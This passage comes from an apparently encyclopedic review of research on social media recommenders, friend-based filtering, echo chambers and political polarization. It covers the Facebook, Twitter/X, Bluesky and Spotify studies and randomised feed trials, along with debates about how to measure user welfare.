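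For liberals, nearly all the loss of exposure to opposing views came from who their friends were and what those friends shared. For conservatives, friends accounted for about five percentage points of the loss and their own clicking for about four. The algorithm's ranking removed between one and two points for each group. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did.

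If choice means clicking, choice had the larger effect for conservatives, while ranking had a slightly larger effect for liberals. Critics, including Christian Sandvig and Zeynep Tufekci, also objected to treating ranking and clicking as competing explanations. Ranking happens first, so whatever it removes is in addition to what people would have avoided anyway.

People click more on stories near the top of a feed, so Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for position so that their click estimates would reflect choice alone. But they counted a story as having appeared even if the software had ranked it fortieth, provided the user scrolled that far. If ranking tended to place cross-cutting stories lower, the resulting reduction in clicks is missing from both the exposure and click estimates.

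Eszter Hargittai also criticized the sample, which covered only about 4% of Facebook's users because few people state their politics on their profiles and the study required regular use of the site. People who advertise their politics probably differ from others in whom they befriend and what they click on. In a note published soon afterwards, the researchers replied that they had chosen this group deliberately, since worries about echo chambers are largely about people who identify with one side and regularly see political news. This is a good reason to study such people, but the percentages may not hold for everyone else.

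Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues worked with Meta on *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), which used aggregated data on 208 million US users around the 2020 election. Software estimated users' ideology, so the study did not have to take it from their profiles. The researchers compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with the news that did appear and the news people engaged with.

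Segregation, the extent to which liberals and conservatives had different news in front of them, was already high at the first of these stages and rose at each later one. A substantial part of the news had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. The part with the conservative audience included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

News from Pages and Groups, which people follow or join because of an interest, was considerably more segregated than news from friends. This may be because friends include relatives, colleagues and old classmates, whom people rarely choose for their politics. Replacing friends' posts with posts from accounts people follow for their content could therefore increase segregation, although the study did not test this.

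Different measures of exposure can give conflicting results, as different measures of polarization can. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao examined the browsing histories of 50,000 US news readers in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016). The average ideological distance between readers was larger when they reached articles through social networks or search engines than when they went straight to a news site, but they also read more from the side they liked less.

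Recommendations from friends can move two people's average reading further apart while also showing each of them more from the other side. Suppose Ana reads only a mildly liberal newspaper, scored −0.1, and Ben reads only a mildly conservative one, scored 0.1. The distance between them is 0.2. Now suppose they instead read ten opinion pieces each, sent by friends. Eight of Ana's score −0.6 and two score 0.6, while Ben gets the reverse. Their averages are then −0.36 and 0.36, so the distance has grown to 0.72, although each now reads two pieces from the other side.

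### Accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, studied link recommendation using 20 Twitter accounts they created, rather than real users. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, each account started by following one candidate in a close Senate race. Ten of the accounts then followed everyone Twitter suggested in its "Who to Follow" box. The other ten ignored the box and followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, choosing at random but favouring those retweeted most often. Each account followed up to a dozen new people a day for three to eight weeks.

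Duskin and colleagues call the second method social endorsement. It pools the endorsements of everyone an account follows, so it is closer to neighbour aggregation than the first method is. For comparison, the researchers collected the networks of 928 real users who followed the same candidates.

In the table, "same side" is the percentage of followed accounts that leaned towards the starting candidate's party. Density is the share of all possible links between the followed accounts that actually exist, and reciprocity is the share of those existing links that go both ways. The last column is the percentage of these accounts' posts in election week that were about false or misleading election claims.

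| Starting candidate | Source of new contacts | Same side | Density | Reciprocity | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 41% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.08% |
| Democrat | Contacts' retweets | 51% | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.07% |
| Democrat | Real users' own follows | 47% | – | – | 0.11% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 20% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.21% |
| Republican | Contacts' retweets | 79% | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.74% |
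| Republican | Real users' own follows | 43% | – | – | 0.62% |

Twitter's suggestions produced denser networks with more mutual follows, which researchers often treat as signs of an echo chamber. But these networks were the least politically uniform. Following retweets had the opposite result, especially for accounts that started with a Republican. Those accounts first moved towards a more neutral mix, but all of them ended up with a large right-leaning majority.

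Twitter's recommender seems to have made networks more tightly knit without gathering people of one political side. This is a problem for any study that infers like-mindedness from density alone. It also complicates the simulations in which recommending people with shared neighbours made networks more tightly knit and opinions more polarized.

But the networks may have been less uniform because they were less political. Duskin and colleagues labelled an account left- or right-leaning only if at least 80% of its election-related retweets came from one side's prominent accounts. Everyone else counted as neutral, including people who never retweeted anything political. The researchers also report the E-I index,

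$$\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

where $I$ is the number of contacts on the same side as the starting candidate and $E$ is the number outside it. They interpret higher values as more ties between the parties. For the Republican accounts that followed retweets, the same-side share was 79%, and the reported index was −0.58. These match only if $E$ includes neutral accounts as well as Democrats, since $0.21-0.79=-0.58$. The Republican accounts that followed suggestions scored 0.61, which again fits a count of everyone who wasn't on the right. By this index, an account that followed only footballers would score 1, the maximum.

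The popularity of the suggested accounts supports the same conclusion, since very popular accounts may well belong to entertainers or athletes. For accounts with a Republican start, the typical suggested contact had about 232,000 followers, compared with about 29,000 for the typical contact found through retweets. There was still some real political mixing, because two of the Republican accounts ended up following more people on the left than on the right.

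The experiment was also small, with only five accounts for each combination of party and method, and Twitter suspended one account. An account that follows a single politician gives the recommender little information, so a few early suggestions could have determined many of the later ones. None of the accounts posted or liked anything, and those in the first group accepted every suggestion, which real users don't do. The figures for misleading posts cover everything the contacts published, without any ranking, so they show what an account might have seen.

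Real users' networks fell between the two methods on political uniformity. Duskin and colleagues suggest that the interaction between suggestions and users' choices is needed to explain the echo chambers observed online. Their data are consistent with this, although real users also differed from the test accounts in other ways, such as following more verified accounts.

Earlier audits that Duskin and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, the first contacts a test account followed affected how dense and politically uniform its network became. In another, Twitter's ranked feed contained more varied sources than the chronological feed but may have widened partisan differences. They also cite evidence that when Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" in 2010, everyone gained followers but popular accounts gained most. In the estimation experiments, only groups with one dominant person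 failed to improve reliably, so a recommender that favors popular accounts could affect how well people learn from each other even if it leaves the political mix unchanged.

The latest research has shifted from follow suggestions to post ranking. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

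### Zhihu's move towards social filtering

In *The Daily Me Versus the Daily Others* (2023), Jia Liu and Ziwei Cong used a policy change at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, to study social filtering more directly. Social filtering recommends what a user's contacts have chosen. According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhihu's shift towards it mainly concentrated users' interests.

This fits Li and Zhou's tests on recorded ratings, in which recommenders usually suggested a smaller share of the catalogue when they used social data. It also fits simulations by Chaney and colleagues, in which social filtering made people's choices more alike. Zhihu is a more realistic case than either, because its users could respond to what they saw and the system could learn from their responses.

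As with low catalogue coverage, what the concentration means for polarization depends on whether everyone moved towards the same topics or each circle moved towards its own. Interests are also different from opinions. Two people who once read about cookery, football and housing but now read only about housing have narrower interests and more in common, but they may disagree about rents as much as ever.

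### Choices that software has already shaped

People choose their friends, which limits what any of these records can show about recommendation through friends. Suppose Ana, a liberal, would have had 30 conservatives among her 100 friends if she had found them all herself, but has only 20 because the platform suggested people from her existing circle. A study like the one from 2015 would count 20 and attribute the entire shortage of conservative news to her friends, although the platform's suggestions caused part of it.

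The reverse can also happen. Suppose Ana never clicks on the articles her conservative cousin shares, and the ranking system learns to leave them out. The study would count the missing articles as an effect of ranking, although her own choices led to it. In each case, the study could measure every stage accurately and still divide responsibility incorrectly.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, as the step from 10 million users to 208 million shows. Shalizi and Thomas identified a similar problem for friends' behaviour, where an unrecorded trait can affect both whom people befriend and what they do. Wang and colleagues describe newer methods that model what a system shows and what satisfies users as two separate processes, to distinguish people's own biases from the system's selection. These methods still need assumptions about why people saw what they saw. Test accounts avoid the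 problem because they have no preferences, but for the same reason they can't show which suggestions a real person would accept.

Bakshy and colleagues and González-Bailón and colleagues measured what appeared on people's screens and what they did with it, but not whether their views changed. As the simulations showed, whether views change depends on how people respond to opposing ones.

In a randomised trial, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people to X's algorithmic feed made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Researchers therefore cannot assume that people chose the accounts they follow without an algorithm's influence.

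## Randomised trials on live platforms

Researchers can't fully separate the effects of people's choices from those of the software using platform records, because each has been shaping the other for years. Randomised trials avoid part of this problem. Researchers give a random group of users a different feed and keep the usual feed for the rest. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the new feed is the likely cause.

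Most of these trials measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Surveys typically ask people to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and researchers subtract one rating from the other. Affective polarization is different from opinion spread and group separation, since people can come to dislike the other party more without changing their minds about any policy. Researchers usually give effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to the 54th percentile.

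### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta employees ran several trials together around the 2020 US election. Three of them changed Facebook feeds for about three months.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo-chamber theory most directly. For a random half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook demoted everything from friends, Pages and groups that its software classified as sharing the user's political leaning, whether or not the posts were about politics. On a typical day, a person in the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. A person in the treated group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources.

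Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and posts from the other side rose only from about 55 to 71 a day. Participants also became more likely to engage with a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to engage with a post from the other side, which partly offset the change.

None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed significantly. These included affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. The largest estimate, 0.056, was for an increase in how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect.

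One likely reason is that Facebook users see little politics. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median US user saw. If the same share of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day was political, participants lost only three or four political posts a day.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which put the newest posts first. They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, including the control groups. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports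 no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

The third trial, also led by Guess, comes closest to testing recommendation by friends, because a friend who reshares a news story is in effect recommending it. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a trial in which Facebook removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group within a sample of about 23,000. By Iyer's figures, friends' share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points, while Groups gained 8 and Pages gained 2. The group saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, though it is uncertain whether this would hold for Facebook users in general. Polarization did not change significantly.

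The table shows the percentage of posts from like-minded sources and from sources on the other side. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Feed | Like-minded | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |

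Only Nyhan and colleagues changed the balance between the sides much. The chronological feed and the feed without reshares both contained less content from each side, so the balance hardly changed, and those trials provide little evidence about whether a more balanced feed would reduce polarization.

A later paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes another trial that lasted several months. People in the trial saw about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation, and this again had no measurable effect on many outcomes.

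### Offering people the other side's news

For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy changed which news outlets people subscribed to on Facebook without changing the platform's ranking. In early 2018, he recruited more than 37,000 US users. He offered a random third of them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, offered another third up to four conservative ones, and made no offer to the rest. About half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. About 17,000 people answered a follow-up survey roughly two months later.

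The subscriptions changed which news sites people visited. Seeing news from the other side also made people feel less negative about the opposing party, though only by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Levy found no evidence that it changed their political opinions.

Levy's result seems to contradict the experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which following a liberal account made Republicans more conservative. But Bail's participants were paid to follow that account, while Levy's were offered subscriptions to established news outlets and could decline them.

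Levy also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from outlets with opposing political views, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. Following a source therefore makes its posts available to the feed, but the ranking still determines how many a person sees.

### How X's ranked feed changed whom people follow

In 2020, Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds drew mostly on the same friends, Pages and groups. X's two feeds in 2023 differed in their sources as well as their order. The Following feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first, while For You reordered those posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues paid active US users to stay on one of these feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

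The ranked For You feed cut the share of posts from news organizations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, 5.4% were conservative in the Following feed and 9.3% in For You. For Republicans and Independents, the figures were 52.4% and 54.2%. Democrats' own choice of accounts therefore gave them a more one-sided feed than the algorithm did, but the algorithm also promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side.

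The effect on opinions depended on which feed people had used before the trial. About a quarter (1,206 people) had used the Following feed. Those who moved to For You became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the Following feed. Among the 3,759 people who had started on For You, moving to the Following feed had no significant effect on political opinions. Neither move changed affective polarization or partisanship.

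Gauthier and colleagues explain the result by proposing that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. They collected the lists of accounts followed by 2,387 participants, 556 of whom had started on the Following feed. Among those 556, the figure for conservative accounts was 8.0% for people who stayed on the Following feed and 11.7% for those who moved to For You. People did not follow more liberal accounts or more news outlets.

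These two percentages are probably the average share of a person's followed accounts that were conservative, although the paper describes them as the chance that a person follows any conservative account. The confidence interval for the difference, from 0.5 to 7.0 percentage points, is too narrow for a yes-or-no outcome in a group of 556, and another chart in the paper labels the measure a share. On this reading, someone who follows 200 accounts would follow about 23 conservative accounts instead of 16.

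To check what these users would see if they turned the algorithm off again, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in participants' Following feeds, whichever feed they were using. After the trial, the Following feeds of people who had moved to For You contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never moved. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the Following feed, like the participants as a whole, this result depends on about 150 people.

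The algorithm therefore partly shapes the follow graph, which adds to the doubts about how the 2015 Facebook study divided responsibility between users and software. A chronological feed of followed accounts also isn't a neutral baseline, because the algorithm may have influenced which accounts users followed. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect on X in 2023 and on Facebook in 2020.

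The difference on X could also reflect who chose the Following feed. People had to select it actively, and those who did were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results. They acknowledge that the groups may still have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, which could affect how people respond to a new feed.

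The parties' average opinions may have moved further apart even though affective polarization did not change. Republicans and Independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift in opinion, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Reranking posts by what they contain

Most of the trials so far selected posts by source or time. Trials that selected them by content have been more successful at reducing affective polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier trial in which Piccardi and colleagues demoted posts in people's X feeds that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After ten days, people's feelings towards the opposing party had warmed by about 2 degrees on the 100-point thermometer.

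From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues tested five new rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. One ranking replaced political posts with others that a language model rated as valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. A second promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and a third added stories from 95 news outlets with varied politics.

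Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. Two rankings had significant effects on their own: the one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the one that added news. The news ranking is similar to Levy's offer of new outlets, except that people did not have to subscribe.

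The effect is small, and polarization was one of ten outcomes tested. Three of the ten results were significant, whereas one alone could easily have been luck. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankings.

None of the five rankings selected posts by whether the user followed the author, but the results can still be compared with those of Nyhan and colleagues. Their trial could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations among its own participants, so it would probably have detected an effect like the one Stray and colleagues found. This suggests that a post's content may matter more than which side its source is on. The evidence is indirect because the trials took place four years apart and only one of them included X and Reddit.

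*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one for 806 users, who rated how each post made them feel about both parties. Posts from the ranked timeline left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other. The paper's interpretation is that ranking shows people more polarizing posts than their choice of accounts alone would. These were immediate reactions to single posts. In the trial by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of ranked posts had no detectable effect on affective polarization, so such reactions may fade or be too small to show up in a general survey.

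A trial on Bluesky, which lets outside developers build feeds, combined the follow graph with a limit on extreme users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) covers 2,000 US partisans who used one of three feeds for eight weeks during the 2024 campaign. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. Participants were told that their feed would depend partly on their own network of friends. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), engagement ranking amplified toxic political posts, and the redesigned feed reduced that amplification.

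In Tang, Huang and Sang's simulation, giving less weight to friends with extreme tastes reduced polarization. The Bluesky result partly supports that argument, since changing the weights changed what real people saw. It is weaker evidence that their own views would then become less polarized.

### Friends' recommendations and variety

Friends' recommendations could also narrow what people read, listen to and buy, so political attitudes are only part of the question. For *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012), Eytan Bakshy and colleagues ran an experiment on 253 million Facebook users, randomly withholding some of the links their friends had shared. People who saw a friend's link were much more likely to share it themselves. Close friends had more influence individually, but more distant contacts, who are far more numerous, spread most of the new information.

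This is a reason to be cautious about recommenders that give more weight to the friends most like the user. This weighting can improve accuracy, as the tests on recorded ratings showed, but it may reduce the influence of the contacts who provide most of the new content.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a trial on Spotify in which David Holtz and colleagues recommended podcasts to about 900,000 users in 17 countries. Some users got recommendations based on their own music listening, and others got podcasts that were popular with people of a similar age and background. Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. They also made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, while making listening across the whole population about 6% more diverse.

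In the Spotify trial, personalized recommendations narrowed individual listeners' choices and made listeners differ more from one another than recommendations based on popularity did. Critics expect the same pattern between circles of friends, but the trial did not use friends' tastes. To find out what averaging over friends' tastes does, a trial would have to measure variety within each person's choices, within circles and between circles.

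### What trials on individual users can miss

Some critics doubt the independence of the 2020 trials because Meta helped to run them. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration. Wagner thought Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but considered the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Nyhan and colleagues reply that the academics published their analysis plan before seeing the data, had final control over the text and took no money from Meta, and that Meta could not block publication.

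A more specific criticism is that Meta altered the feed that the control groups saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In the chronological-feed trial, the ranked feed had 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. Using different data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views across Facebook fell by about 24% after the election, so the emergency changes may account for a good part of the difference between the two feeds.

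Suppose the changes cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% during the last seven of the trial's thirteen weeks and did not affect the chronological feed. Without the changes, by a rough calculation, the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. Bagchi and colleagues caution that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden a larger effect.

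Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The problem is also less serious for the other two Facebook trials. In both, the treated and control groups used the ranked feed, so the emergency changes applied to everyone and the comparison remained fair. But the results come from a period when Facebook's ranking suppressed false claims more than usual.

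Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of years of use. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their trial could not capture these long-term effects, although they found no difference between new and long-standing Facebook users. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after ten days, so short trials can still detect some effects.

It may matter more that Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content. For ethical reasons, they did not increase it, and they note that adding it might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. The results on X make this asymmetry more plausible, since turning the algorithm on changed opinions and turning it off did not. Leaving a platform may also have effects that changing its feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less polarized.

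The hardest objection to answer is that these trials changed what a few people saw but left the rest of the platform unchanged. When Guess and colleagues gave someone a chronological feed, that person's friends still had ranked feeds. The algorithm could influence what those friends chose to share, and so still affect the treated user indirectly.

Trials on individual users also can't show how ranking affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, people learn from this what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. In Nyhan and colleagues' trial, about 11,700 of the 231 million monthly US users, or roughly one in 20,000, had the altered feed. A Page with 20,000 followers would on average have had one follower in the treated group. If that person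 stopped seeing the Page's posts, its owner would not notice and would have no reason to post anything different.

If Facebook demoted like-minded sources for everyone, the owner of one of those sources might lose much of their audience and start writing for people outside it. Stray and colleagues expect their own rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopted them, partly for this reason. But what people post could also change for the worse. For example, a chronological feed for everyone would reward people for posting as often as possible.

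Researchers could measure some of these effects by changing the feeds of whole communities at once and comparing those communities with others whose feeds stay the same. This would work best where people mainly follow others in their own community. On a platform where most posts come from strangers across the country, even a large town would receive most of its content from people whose feeds had not changed and who therefore had no reason to post differently.

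## Whether users are better off

The platform trials mostly measured political attitudes. A feed could waste people's time without changing those attitudes, or please people while making them more partisan, so its effect on users' welfare is a separate question.

### Four meanings of welfare

Researchers and platforms judge welfare in at least four ways. Accuracy is how well the suggestions match what a person would choose. Satisfaction is what the person reports when asked. For example, *Power to the people* (Bourke, McCarthy and Smyth, 2011) tried several ways of choosing neighbours from a user's social graph and examined users' satisfaction with the recommendations and trust in them. Time spent comes from the platform's records. The fourth measure is how well the suggestions fit a person's considered values, meaning what they care about on reflection, which may differ from what holds their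 attention.

Time spent can rise while the other three fall. Suppose Ana opens an app to see her sister's photos. If the photos are at the top of her feed, she looks at them and leaves after five minutes. If the app scatters them among videos she didn't ask for, she may stay for twenty minutes and regret it. The platform would then record four times as much use, even though its suggestions were worse.

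Ranking by predicted actions can have a similar effect. X's published weights count a predicted reply ten times as much as a like. Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of liking her cousin's holiday post and a 5% chance of replying to an infuriating post by a politician she follows. If she would do nothing else with either post, the politician's post ranks higher.

Total time also gives more weight to heavy users. If eight people spend 15 minutes a day on a platform and two spend three hours, those two account for 75% of the time. Their preferences may be unusual. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported in 2026 that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but that among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. Perhaps people who like algorithmic feeds use social media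 more, or heavy use gets people accustomed to them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

Satisfaction can also depend on when researchers ask. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that measured only clicks and immediate enjoyment would therefore choose the version people were less willing to use again.

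More time on a platform also did not mean greater satisfaction when Stray and colleagues tested five rankings on live platforms. On average, the rankings increased time on X by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) a day and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. Users reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being did not change. The increase on X was small, and the people who spent longer there may not be the ones who reported worse experiences.

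### Suggestions from friends and from software

Social recommenders are based on the assumption that friends make good suggestions. *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* (Sinha and Swearingen, 2001) tested this with 19 people, mostly Berkeley students. Each participant tried three book or film recommendation websites and received three suggestions from each of three friends.

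Participants rated 85% of their friends' suggestions as good, compared with 46% of the websites'. The shares that were both interesting and new to the participant were 67% and 33%. Yet 11 of the 19 participants chose one of the websites when asked which source had given the best set overall.

List length may explain part of this. If 67% of friends' suggestions are new and interesting, nine suggestions include about six that are. The websites' lists averaged between 7 and 20 items, so even at 33%, a long list from one website could offer just as many. Seven participants also said they liked the websites for suggesting things they had never heard of, whereas friends mostly reminded people of interests they already had.

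The participants knew which suggestions came from friends, and several said they trusted those more. The websites were also at a disadvantage because they had to treat everyone as a new user.

The friends in the study were also choosing for a particular person, which is different from neighbour aggregation. Ben may love westerns and know that Ana hates them. If she asks him for a film, he will suggest something else, but a system that averages her friends' ratings will count his five stars for a western.

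Bourke, O'Mahony and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering For Recommendation In Online Social Networks*, came closer to testing aggregation, using 42,550 Facebook profiles. They predicted which links, videos and places people had shared, based on similar users drawn from the whole population, the person's friends only, or friends of friends. Using friends or friends of friends was generally about 15% to 20% more accurate than using everybody, although a typical user had only 190 friends. For places, using friends only was about 33% more accurate, presumably because friends often live near each other.

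These scores measure accuracy, not satisfaction. They probably also overstate how useful friends' data is, because Facebook was already showing people what their friends shared. *Friends, Strangers, and the Value of Ego Networks for Recommendation* (2013) reports that the benefit of friends' data depends on how strongly tastes cluster among friends, which varied between films, music and Twitter hashtags.

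Social data can also be used to show friends' names beside an item. According to the handbook chapter *Social Recommender Systems*, people can judge a suggestion better when they know whom it came from. But in a music recommendation experiment in *Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013), this kind of information had only some influence on whether people said they would try an artist. Their answers had little relation to how they rated the artist after listening. A friend's name may therefore increase clicks without making people happier with what they find.

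Recommendation through friends can also put people off. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Sun and other researchers tested a fitness-plan recommender on 341 people. Participants trusted its suggestions less when the explanation revealed that the suggestions were based on friends' activity. They mentioned concerns about privacy and identity, and preferred suggestions based on their own behaviour. Exercise is more personal than music, so people may not react this way to every kind of recommendation.

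### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), also compared Twitter timelines by what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

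The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group expressed in tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
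| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. But users said its tweets were only slightly better overall, and its political tweets were worse than those from accounts they followed.

The ranked timeline both ordered tweets by predicted engagement and included tweets from strangers. Either difference could have produced the political tweets that people disliked, so this result doesn't show that following people is a better guide to users' wishes than ranking.

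The ranked feed doesn't always produce more engagement either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of X moving everyone to a chronological feed of followed accounts. The model counts an account as followed if the user retweeted it the month before. In the model, retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average but rose in about a third of the months.

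Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This stated-preference timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked one.

The stated-preference timeline also favoured the user's own side. Almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the user's side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the ranked timeline. The two timelines also did not differ significantly in how their tweets made users feel about either side.

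This result may depend on the small pool of tweets. Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement, so the pool may have included few civil posts from the other side, which people might have accepted more often. Milli and colleagues also contrast their finding with research by Agan and others on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the advantage of people's own racial or religious group. People may see favoring their own race as a bias to correct, but favoring their own party as a considered choice.

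### Whether X's feed conflicts with its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with its users' values. In autumn 2024, they recruited 715 US users and measured how important each considered 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model then estimated which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed.

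The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with how often posts from accounts they followed expressed each one. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 would mean they were opposite. The average correlation was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that broadly share their values.

They then examined which of these posts X's ranking was more likely to promote. The correlation between users' values and the values it promoted was −0.15 on average, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote posts that expressed caring and dependability. All these posts came from accounts the users followed, so posts from strangers can't explain the difference, though they might explain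 the one in the Twitter audit.

A feed can still match a user's values overall when the correlation is negative. Suppose Ana values caring more than tradition, and of 100 posts by accounts she follows, 30 express caring and 10 express tradition. If the ranking shows her a tenth fewer caring posts and a fifth more tradition posts, she sees 27 and 12. The ranking has moved her feed away from her values, but she still sees more than twice as many posts expressing caring as tradition.

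*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found similar results with a different method. Participants reranked their feeds by the values they wanted to see. The new order did not correlate with their engagement-based order, which suggests that engagement ranking ignores users' values more than it opposes them.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. The values in posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their own at 0.22 to 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, X may treat the replies as a sign of interest and show them more such posts.

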